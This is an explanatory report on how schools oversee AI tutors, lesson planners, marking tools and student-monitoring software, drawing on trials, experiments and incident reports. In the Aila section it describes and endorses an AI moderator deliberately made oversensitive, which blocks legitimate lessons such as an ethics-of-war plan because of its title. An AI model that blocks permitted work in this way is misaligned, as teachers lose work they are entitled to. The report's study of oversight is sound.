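Students probably did better with supervised LearnLM than with a human tutor alone, though they may have done equally well or slightly worse. They answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after a supervised LearnLM session, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. The difference between the two kinds of tutoring was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. This means that, given the data and the statistical model, there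 is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in that range. The LearnLM Team puts the chance that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6%.

Students in the trial received only approved messages, so this result applies to the model and the tutor together. It does not show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", which is how *Research Notes*, a summary from Stanford University, interprets it.

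### What approval costs

The LearnLM Team also ran a small simulation, in which six tutors worked while six others played students. Working alone, a tutor could keep up 2.3 conversations at once before asking for help or falling more than a minute behind. With LearnLM drafting, this rose to 3.5. Each supervised session took longer, but tutors still got through about 16% more sessions an hour. The policing paper's argument is therefore too strong for this case, because full checking preserved a little of the time saving.

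At that pace, a supervising tutor completed about 41 sessions an hour. A typical session had about eight turns, so if each turn needed one draft, the tutor had about 11 seconds to read and approve each draft. If all thirty students in a class were chatting at once, the school would need nine tutors.

LearnLM cost less than half a penny per session, while the tutor's time cost about 86p, so a vendor has a financial reason to remove the tutor. Existing trials provide little evidence of what would happen then. Eedi's *Launched*, which describes the first findings as "signposts, not conclusions", announced a larger trial in 2026 with 1,525 students in ten schools and results due that summer. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, lists four groups. Two use AI, and in both of them expert tutors supervise the model's messages.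 Because there is no unsupervised AI group, the trial can't measure what supervision adds.

A third Eedi trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), may be closer to ordinary use. It started in 28 UK schools in September 2026. The AI opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins if the student asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone approving individual messages. If nobody does, the student has to realise that something is wrong before an adult gets involved.

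### A teacher between the AI and the class

Approval takes much less effort with Aila, the lesson-planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body funded by England's Department for Education. Oak launched Aila in September 2024 to help teachers plan lessons for students aged 5 to 16, who never use it themselves. *Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes four safeguards, three of which operate before the teacher sees a finished plan.

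First, Aila's standing instructions to the model set out what is suitable for the students' age and the national curriculum. A filter then screens what the teacher types and blocks attempts to manipulate the model. Repeated attempts can lead to a ban. Next, a separate AI moderator scores each section of the lesson plan from 1 to 5 in several categories, with 5 meaning no concern. A lower score for sensitive content, such as upsetting language, adds a guidance note for the teacher. A lower score in a "toxic" category, such as encouraging self-harm, blocks the lesson, ends the session and alerts Oak's staff.

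The moderator receives neither Aila's instructions nor the teacher's request, so neither can influence its decisions. It therefore makes some crude mistakes, and might block a lesson called "weapons of mass destruction" because of the title, although the plan could be a suitable religious studies lesson on the ethics of war. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the moderator's decisions are not always consistent, and they deliberately made it oversensitive. This seems right for a planning tool, because a teacher whose lesson is wrongly blocked loses some time but can plan it another way.

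The fourth safeguard is the teacher, whom Oak expects to review the plan before and after downloading it. Conditions for this review are far better than in a live chat, because the teacher can read the plan when it suits them and one reading covers the whole class. But the moderator screens for harmful or sensitive content, not for factual errors such as a wrong date in a history lesson. The last check for those errors is the teacher's own knowledge, so Urquhart's warning about non-specialists applies here. Oak also cannot make anyone read carefully, and a teacher who downloads a plan at 8.50 for a 9.00 lesson formally counts as a human check even if they barely read it.

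Oak and the teacher share responsibility, which is reasonable. Urquhart writes that Oak is accountable for the tool and that the teacher remains the decision-maker. Oak should therefore answer for a moderator that lets through instructions for making a weapon, and the teacher for using a lesson that is unsuitable for a class with a recently bereaved student. Responsibility for a factual error that a non-specialist could not have spotted is not clearly either's.

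### Why a class of thirty changes the problem

When students chat with an AI directly, it quickly becomes impossible for a teacher to approve every reply before release. If thirty students each send one message a minute, the teacher has two seconds for each reply, but a fifty-word reply takes about 12 seconds to read. At this rate, a 50-minute lesson would produce 1,500 replies and five hours of reading.

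Teachers have run into a milder version of this problem. In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), a study of American classrooms, teachers said live monitoring helped them see quickly which students needed attention. They still had to review transcripts from across the class to check that students were using the AI properly.

The usual alternative is to read a sample of messages afterwards. How well this works depends on how common the problem is. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and a member of staff reads 200 chosen at random. Each message has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so the chance that all 200 are harmless is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. That leaves about an 18% chance of finding at least one harmful message. The table gives the chance of finding at least one problem for other rates and sample sizes.

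| How common the problem is | 50 messages read | 200 messages read | 1,000 messages read | 3,000 messages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 18% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 26% |

Sampling is good at finding common faults. If the tutor gives away the answer in one reply out of twenty, a head of department who reads fifty replies will almost certainly notice, and the vendor can fix the problem for everyone. Sampling gives almost no protection against rare and serious harms, because most harmful messages will be missed and the student has already read any that are found. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, someone would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take ten hours at 12 seconds each.

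A sample with no problems can also be falsely reassuring. If a reviewer finds no problems in 200 messages, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one problem in every 67 messages.

Software can narrow the search by flagging the messages most likely to matter, but it misses some. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which even the best moderation system missed about one in three risky interactions between young people and generative AI. If a filter of this quality removed two thirds of the harmful messages from our example, about one in 3,000 of the remaining messages would be harmful, and a random sample of 200 would have a 6% chance of including one. It makes more sense to sample messages that the filter nearly flagged, along with those from times and topics where trouble is more likely, and to keep a smaller random sample in case the filter consistently misses some kinds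 of harmful message.

### Matching the check to the tool

The phrase "human in the loop" is too vague to show which check a school needs. *From Misconceptions to Evidence* (2026), a study of science teachers designing AI learning apps, argues that an oversight rule must name the decision the teacher oversees, such as editing feedback, grading evidence or handling an exception. Once a school has named the decision, it can ask how long that decision can wait and how many such decisions there are.

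Approval before release suits lesson plans, written feedback, school reports and messages to parents, because there are relatively few of them and they can usually wait until a teacher has read them. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* distinguishes work that a teacher can check against the textbook, such as a question paper, from work that depends on knowing the student, such as encouragement or a message to a parent. The second kind should stay with the teacher who knows the student.

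Marks and predictions that affect a student's future also need approval, and the person approving them should form a judgement before seeing the tool's output. Sterz and colleagues suggest this order because seeing the output first pulls a person's judgement towards it. Doing this for every worksheet would use up the time the tool saves, so a school could reserve it for end-of-term grades, set changes and a small random sample of ordinary marking. The random sample would also show how often teachers and the tool disagree.

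Monitoring software has to rely on alerts and escalation, which work only if someone is on duty and has time to respond. False alarms use up that time.

A live AI tutor needs a combination of safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping a person in the loop for each decision when the people affected are vulnerable. Taken literally, this would require a human tutor to approve every chatbot reply to a child, at roughly Eedi's staffing levels. Few schools could pay for that. They can instead have the vendor restrict what the tutor will discuss, review samples for common teaching faults, and send signs of danger to the safeguarding lead at once. None of these steps lets a person stop the first bad reply, so preventing it depends on how well someone tested the tutor before students used it.

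Eedi's level of supervision might not have helped Tess either, because the tutors in the 2025 trial were on call during class hours and she wrote her message at 7.40 in the evening.

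## How well do teachers catch the errors of AI marking?

Marks are among the easier AI outputs to check, and AI marking can be accurate. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) tested AI models on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already graded each student's exam. The best set-up differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

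This accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. When they added a short passage telling the models to grade strictly, 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) either were off by at least eight marks on average or stopped marking. On a second exam, the same passage made ten models worse and seven better. A vendor could therefore spoil a whole class's marks by changing a sentence, and the teacher might be the only person able to notice.

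### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The most direct test of whether teachers notice errors in AI marking was done in Greece. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) recruited 1,339 serving teachers, mostly through schools and education authorities, for a short online experiment. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a list showing whether each answer was right or wrong, and an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10.

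For about half the teachers, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had given the 5 or that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The main measure was the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair mark:

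gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

Suppose the fair mark is 8 and a teacher raises the 5 to 6. The gap is |6 − 8| = 2. It would be 3 if the teacher kept the 5 and 0 if the teacher gave an 8. A teacher who gave a 9 would have a gap of 1, because a mark that is too high counts the same as one that is too low.

| | Harsh error (fair mark 8) | Lenient error (fair mark 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teachers | 677 | 662 |
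| Average gap, colleague's mark | 1.384 | 1.930 |
| Average gap, AI's mark | 1.584 | 1.813 |
| Raw difference | +0.200 | −0.117 |
| Difference adjusted for subject and county (95% confidence interval) | +0.264 (0.039 to 0.490) | −0.116 (−0.639 to 0.406) |
| Difference also adjusted for teachers' characteristics (95% confidence interval) | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

Goulas and colleagues' main finding is that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger when teachers believed an AI had given the mark. They calculate this from very slightly different figures in their text, dividing a regression estimate of 0.302 by the 1.386 gap under the human label. The raw averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%. The regression adjusts for chance differences between the randomly assigned groups in teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics. This adjustment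 is standard, but 22% is the largest of the available estimates, and its confidence interval runs from about 8% to 36%.

Checking was also poor under the human label. The remaining gap of 1.386 points was 46% of the original three-point error, compared with 53% under the AI label. The mark itself therefore seems to matter more than whether it is labelled as human or AI. Psychologists call this pull towards a number already seen "anchoring", and a school would have to deal with it even if its teachers had no special trust in AI.

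The experiment can't show exactly how strong the anchoring was, because no group marked the exercise without seeing the 5. Some teachers might have given four right answers out of five a 7 anyway, for instance if they thought the wrong answer was the most important one. But when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point, the effect of the AI label remained.

The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient errors. It may still have an effect, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include one as large as the effect for harsh marks. A separate test did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient errors. Teachers were not good at correcting lenient marks under either label, and at least 60% of the error remained.

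### Which teachers deferred, and why

After marking, the teachers rated whoever had given the 5 for ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the two ratings overlap. The other three ratings had no clear role. For lenient marks, low ratings of the AI on all five qualities were associated with stronger corrections.

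The researchers suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. This is plausible, since people often assume a severe critic is clever, but the evidence is thin. The teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have rated the AI as able in order to justify leaving its 5 alone. The paper is also inconsistent about the ratings. One passage links the AI label to higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but according to another, teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases.

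The effect of the label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, humanities teachers and those confident with technology. It was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero among older teachers, science and maths teachers, and those with less education or less confidence with technology. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Even so, schools have little reason to assume that the teachers who are keenest on AI will be the best at checking its marking.

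These results come from one exercise per teacher in a survey that typically took seven minutes, with no real student and a 50-cent charity donation as the incentive. Teachers might take more care over a student they know. They might also do worse with a pile of essays late at night, since this exercise only required them to count four right answers and multiply by two. The experiment tested only one wrong mark, so it can't show whether teachers would catch an error of a different size, such as a 2 that should be an 8.

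### Overriding the AI when it is right

Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other adults to judge whether tutors' messages praised students effectively. When participants had AI help, the AI was correct on 16 of every 20 messages.

Seeing the AI's verdicts barely improved the tutors' overall accuracy, which rose from 69.6% to 70.3%, well below the AI's 80%. On messages that the AI got right, seeing its verdict reduced the tutors' error rate from 25% to 21%. But on messages that it got wrong, seeing the verdict raised their error rate from 52% to 66%, which nearly cancelled out the gain.

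The other adults followed the AI more often than the tutors did, whether it was right or wrong. Across all versions of the task, they were also slightly more accurate, at 74.7% against 71.2%. A school that counted overrides as proof of careful oversight would have preferred the tutors, the less accurate group. The tutors did catch more of the AI's mistakes, which may matter more to a student than average accuracy. But the tutors were 22 years old on average, and the task was to judge praise rather than mark work, so the result may not hold for experienced teachers.

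Chen and colleagues also tested whether explanations help. When the AI gave written reasons for its verdicts, participants followed more of its wrong advice and rejected less of its right advice. They took longer, and their accuracy did not change significantly. A marking tool that justifies each score in a confident paragraph may therefore persuade teachers more without being easier to check.

Teachers may not know that they are reading AI output. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany one piece of feedback each, written by an expert, a fellow trainee or a language model, on a maths learning goal. Only 36% of those who received the AI's feedback identified its source correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. The trainees seem to have judged who wrote the feedback by its length. They rated AI feedback more highly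 if they thought a person had written it, but their beliefs about the author did not affect how much of the advice they used.

The trainees were receiving feedback, not checking it for errors, but the result still casts doubt on whether teachers can spot AI comments by their style. A school could hide the AI label to prevent the extra deference in the Greek result, but teachers would then not know which marks a machine had given.

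### What teachers noticed in real classrooms

Teachers notice some errors in practice. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington State who tried an AI grading platform with their own classes. The AI graded a median of 92% of submitted work. Teachers liked its written comments but distrusted its scores. One found that the AI had marked some students out of 20, although the teacher had set the total at 10. Another saw it deduct points for things that weren't in the rubric. In a follow-up survey that 13 teachers completed, 18% called the feedback incorrect or misleading.

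Students caught problems too. An English teacher's class asked why such positive comments came with such low scores, and whether the grades were right.

These teachers were volunteers describing the errors they had noticed. Nobody re-marked the 936 pieces of work to count the errors they had missed, and a wrong total is much easier to notice than a believable 5 that should have been an 8. Their distrust of AI marking does not show that they caught most errors either. The Greek teachers were also slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade students' work, yet when the AI marked too harshly, they left about half of the error in place.

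### How Massachusetts mis-scored 1,400 essays

State testing uses automated marking on a larger scale, and software may score hundreds of thousands of essays before any teacher sees a result. Massachusetts uses it for the essays in its annual tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's education department (DESE), describes the checks. In grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14), the computer gives the first score and trained people score 10% of the essays again. In grade 10, every essay gets one score from the computer and one from a person.

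*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays received wrong scores in 2025 because of what the department called a temporary technical issue. The errors affected 145 districts, or about ten essays per district, although the article gives an average of one or two students.

A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not match the students' essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-marked three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The computer had given the third essay 0 out of 7, and Crocker-Roberge gave it 6.

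The district could report this in time because the state sends schools preliminary results and gives them a period to raise queries. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state also re-examined the spread of scores in randomly selected batches and had resolved the problem by early August, before families normally receive full reports. It isn't clear whether people or software did the rescoring.

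It is also unclear why the 10% check did not reveal the problem first. If it had covered a random tenth of all the essays, people would have read about 140 of the 1,400 affected ones. But these would have been scattered among 75,000 readings, and 140 extra disagreements would change the overall agreement rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which someone watching that rate could easily miss. A rule that sends every large disagreement, such as a 0 against a 6, to another person would be much more likely to expose the fault.

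Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for such important tests. Checking more essays would certainly correct more individual marks, but it would be less helpful for finding a rare fault if the state still looked mainly at averages.

In December 2023, Texas began grading written answers with a scoring engine, which the state distinguishes from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Schools asked for 64,489 rescores of reading tests in spring 2026, up from 21,620 the year before (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). People did all the rescoring and raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests.

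Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up and people the other 42%, so human marks need checking too. These figures don't show whether computers or people mark better, because schools choose which scores to challenge and the engine does most of the marking. Rescoring on request probably misses most lenient errors, since a school has little reason to query a generous score.

### Which marking procedures the evidence favours

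The easiest remedy is to warn teachers that the AI makes mistakes, but the evidence that this works is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted fictional tissue samples by colour, with help from a simulated AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample.

In the first experiment, people told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of those samples. People told that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and people told nothing about accuracy misjudged 29%. In the second experiment, a general warning reduced these errors from about 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning barely helped while the AI was on. The error rate was 32% for people who saw the warning and 35% for those who didn't. People who worked without the AI made errors on 4% of the samples.

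A warning is worth having because it takes almost no effort to add, but a school shouldn't count it as a safeguard. If the vendor publishes an accuracy figure, it should probably state the error rate as well.

The 4% figure is also some of the best evidence for having teachers mark the work before they see the AI's score. People did the task well on their own but worse when they saw a wrong suggestion. However, on another difficult kind of sample, which the AI got right, people working alone made errors 13% of the time and people with the AI 3% to 5%. Teachers who mark first and then compare might avoid being misled by the AI's mistakes and still catch their own, but Vicente and Matute did not test that order, and their participants were not teachers. The case for marking first rests on these indirect results and the anchoring in the Greek experiment.

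A planned follow-up, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), is a registered experiment in which 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work. A third work alone, a third have an ordinary chatbot, and a third have an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Comparison with the teachers working alone should show how far AI moves teachers from the marks they would otherwise give. The trial was due to finish in July 2026, but its registration, last updated in January, contains no results.

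Blind second marking goes further, with a second marker scoring the work without seeing the first mark and someone settling any large difference. Massachusetts's grade 10 scoring is similar, provided the human scorer can't see the computer's score. The school has to decide how large a difference needs settling, because competent markers often disagree by a mark or two.

How well this works depends on the subject. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that sending disagreements to a person was efficient and effective for structured questions with a single right answer. For essays it was little better than choosing scripts at random, so the paper recommends that people either mark all the essays or moderate the results afterwards. A maths department could use disagreements to decide which of Tess's worksheets need a second look,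 but an English department would have to read more of the essays.

Some systems also send a person the answers that the software is unsure about. The Texas Education Agency's own study of its spring 2024 tests, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine performed poorly on answers it had flagged as low-confidence, which supports sending them to human scorers. However, this check doesn't catch answers that the engine scores wrongly with high confidence.

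None of these procedures measures how many errors teachers miss. A school can measure this by planting known wrong marks in a batch, counting how many the teachers correct, and removing the rest before students see them. The Greek experiment was in effect a test of this kind. The same method would have helped measure how many errors tutors missed in Eedi's tutoring trial, where nobody checked the drafts they had accepted.

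Measuring a catch rate requires a reasonably large number of planted errors. If one teacher corrects 10 of 20, the catch rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. Pooling results across a department therefore makes more sense than ranking individual teachers. Planted errors are well suited to measuring how well people check. There is much less evidence that using them makes teachers check better, although practice on real mistakes has helped people in other fields.

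Schools and vendors can test the AI in a similar way by having it re-mark a fixed set of essays whose proper scores they already know. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within the same family of models shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that re-marking 20 fixed essays caught four of the five shifts it examined. Having the model mark each essay several times and averaging the results could not replace this check, because it made the scores steadier but not more accurate.

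This is the best-supported way to catch a change that affects a whole class, such as a new model or a badly worded instruction. It would probably not have caught the fault in Massachusetts. If a fault affects about one essay in 540 at random, a set of 20 has a 4% chance of including an affected essay. The Lowell teacher found that fault by comparing students' essays with their scores.

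## What happens after monitoring software raises an alert about a student?

Staff may have only minutes to respond to an alert about a possible suicide or a gun, whereas a teacher who doubts a mark given by AI can look at the work again the next day. The alert also rarely contains enough information to establish whether the danger is real.

### From detection to action

Account-monitoring software scans what students write and store. In Lawrence, Kansas, a product called Gaggle searched everything connected to the school district's Google accounts, including email and files, for allusions to self-harm, depression, drug use and violence (The Lawrence Times, *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance*, 2024). Weapon detection software scans camera footage instead. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, which looks for objects that resemble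 guns and does not try to identify people (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

Alerts from both kinds of software usually follow the same route. The software flags a message or image, and the vendor's reviewers discard what they judge to be harmless. They send the rest to the school or district, where someone decides whether the danger is real and what to do about it. That may mean talking with the student or calling a parent or the police.

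A vendor's reviewer, a school contact and a police officer can each stop a false alarm, but they know different things. The reviewer sees the flagged item but has never met the student. The school contact, perhaps a counsellor, may know that the whole class is writing about a novel in which someone dies. The officer may know only what the caller said.

Some schools do not use the vendor's reviewers. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* (2026), draft guidance for England and Wales, distinguishes "active" monitoring, where school staff handle every alert, from "pro-active" monitoring, where a specialist company manages the alerts or helps with them. According to the guidance, active monitoring works best where staff have the capacity and safeguarding expertise to handle the number of alerts. The guidance also advises schools that use a specialist company to find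 out whether any of the service is automated. Otherwise, a school may think it is paying for people to review alerts when software is doing the work.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Suppose software watches 10,000 students, of whom 20 are truly at risk. It finds 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That gives 16 true alerts and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,980), so the share of alerts that are right is:

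16 ÷ (16 + 100) ≈ 14%, or about one in seven

The software correctly classifies 99% of safe students, but most of its alerts are still wrong because safe students outnumber those at risk by 499 to 1. The table shows the effect of improving one part of the system.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right | At-risk students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system as described | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
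| Software finds all 20 at-risk students | 20 | 100 | 17% | 0 |
| Software wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest | 16 | 10 | 62% | 4 |
| A reviewer discards 90% of false alerts, but also 5% of true ones | 15 | 10 | 60% | 5 |

Reducing false flags greatly increases the share of alerts that are correct, while better detection barely changes it. A good human reviewer achieves almost the same result as much better software, but misses about one more student.

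Reviewing 116 alerts at 20 minutes each takes nearly 39 hours, 33 of them spent on students who are fine. The reviewer also has to take each alert seriously, even after a long run of false ones. In this example, ten alerts in a row have a 23% chance of all being false, so a run of ten false alerts is no reason to review the eleventh less carefully.

Real systems may do worse than the example. In a test that Saha and colleagues cite, even the best moderation system found fewer than 80% of the risky conversations. The example also counts each student only once. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of safe students every month, it would raise about 1,000 false alerts in a ten-month school year.

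Whether one in seven is good enough depends on the response to the alert. It easily justifies having a counsellor talk privately with a student, but it is a poor reason to send armed police.

### Gaggle in Lawrence, Kansas

Vendors rarely publish their false alert rates, so outsiders depend on districts that keep their own figures. Lurye (2025) obtained the Lawrence school district's figures through a public records request for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

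That leaves a little over a third that officials considered real, which is better than one in seven. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a message about drugs could be a real issue without anyone being in danger. The district's figures also can't show how many students in trouble Gaggle missed.

The Lawrence Journal-World reported that alerts inundated staff when Gaggle went live, and that a district leader apologised to them. Officials still preferred it to their old keyword filter, which had produced 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch. That was too many for anyone to read, and most were false because the filter could not judge context. A district can manage about four alerts a day if someone is assigned to read them.

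Some false alarms were hard to disprove. The district called students from one photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had flagged their photos as containing nudity. By then the photos had automatically disappeared from the students' accounts, so only students who had kept copies could show that the alarm was false. Without those copies, officials would have had no photos to check either. The district later adjusted the settings.

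Current and former students sued the district in federal court in summer 2025, alleging "drag-net searches and seizures" of their work without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the plaintiffs want damages and a jury trial. The district then replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that it had stopped using Gaggle. According to Smith, in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*, the district did not tell the court about the replacement.

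In June 2026 the judge found that the district had not acted in good faith over the students' requests for records (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, 2026). The judge ordered the district to pay the students' legal fees, which came to more than $113,000. The main case was still running in September (Schneider, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, 2026). The fee order suggests how hard it can be for students to find out what the software did, but it does not decide whether the monitoring was lawful.

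### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old who was waiting with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of what followed.

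| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

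The vendor's reviewers missed the mistake, but the district's reviewers caught it within two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation. They handcuffed and searched four students at gunpoint, according to the lawsuit the students filed in November 2026.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. Zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text that cancelled the alert. The principal told investigators that they had tried to reach safety staff, and they noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

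Ten of the fifteen people who received the notification were from the police department, so the police already had the information that would have stopped the response. But the officers heading to the school had a report of a person with a weapon. The district says principals receive these alerts only "for awareness purposes", but a principal is unlikely to treat a picture of an apparent gunman outside their own school as background information.

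The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. That number looks very misleading given the inspector general's figures. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of what the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required a call. Matthews points out that some of the others involved replica weapons or objects worth checking, so not all were errors.

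The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and ignores race and gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, so checking for bias requires comparing false alerts between groups. The student's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police if the students, who are Black, had been white, a question no test of the software could answer.

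*Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That seems too strong, since the district had a review procedure that produced the right answer, though it did not ensure that the answer reached everyone who had seen the alert. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it to people. But the design includes the notifications, which the inspector general found could contribute to the mistake.

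Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but could miss more guns. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon before he fired. Courts have not yet decided either case.

### How good is the evidence that alerts help?

Supporters of monitoring consider one right alert in seven a good result, because a missed warning can end in a student's death, while a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. Students write things at night that no adult would otherwise see, and understaffed schools can't notice everyone who is struggling. Lawrence agreed to pay $162,000 for three years of Gaggle, probably less than one extra counsellor would have cost.

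There are also reports of real interventions. Lawrence officials told the Associated Press that the technology had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A student journalist at a Florida school testing a rival product, Lightspeed Alert, learned that the software had detected a threat against a teacher that two students had typed and then deleted. By her account, adults removed the students about five minutes later. Baltimore County's schools and police showed a county councilman examples of Omnilert helping to prevent "bad outcomes", but their public statement describes none of them.

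The largest figure comes from Gaggle, which estimates that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023, News From The States reports. Gaggle says it analysed 28 billion items in that time and flagged 162 million for review, or about one in 173. The estimate of lives saved deserves little weight, because Gaggle would have to know that each of those students would have died without the alert. A parent or friend might have stepped in, or the student might not have acted on the thought.

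Officials' reports are better evidence, because staff usually find out what was behind an alert. But these officials chose the software and have to defend it, and they have no comparison group of similar students who weren't monitored. A more convincing study would introduce monitoring in some schools a year before others and compare hospital admissions for self-harm. It would need many districts, because with 20 at-risk students in 10,000, a single district would have too few cases.

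Software that reads billions of messages has very probably found some students in danger, but we can't tell from the available figures how many of them were harmed less as a result.

### What alerts can do to students

Hospitalising a student after an alert can count as a success or a harm. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under a state law on people who pose a risk to themselves or others. Some of those students may be alive because they were hospitalised. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that a very high proportion of children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging. We can't say how many of the 72 hospitalisations were necessary without knowing what the doctors found.

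The clearest harm in Lurye's reporting was to a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee in August 2023. After friends teased her by calling her Mexican, she joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that same morning. Her mother says that the police interrogated and strip-searched her and that she spent the night in a cell. A court then confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

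Tennessee had just passed a law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Such a law leaves the person who receives the alert little to decide, even if the rest of the chat shows that the message was a joke. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended, and wished staff had treated the message as "a teachable moment". The vendor can't make staff do that, especially where the law requires them to report the message.

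Students may also stop writing openly. One Lawrence student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Student journalists there objected that the software could search their files, and in April 2024 the district agreed to exempt them. These individual accounts and legal arguments don't measure how much students hold back.

If students do hold back, the software will detect fewer of those at risk, and a smaller share of its alerts will be right. Suppose half the at-risk students in the earlier example wrote about their troubles only on their own phones. True alerts would fall from 16 to 8, false ones would stay at about 100, and only 7% of alerts would be right.

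### What a working procedure needs

The Kenwood case suggests sending an alert only to its reviewers until they have decided what to do. The principal would have waited two minutes, which matters if the gun is real, so the review has to stay that quick. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same thing.

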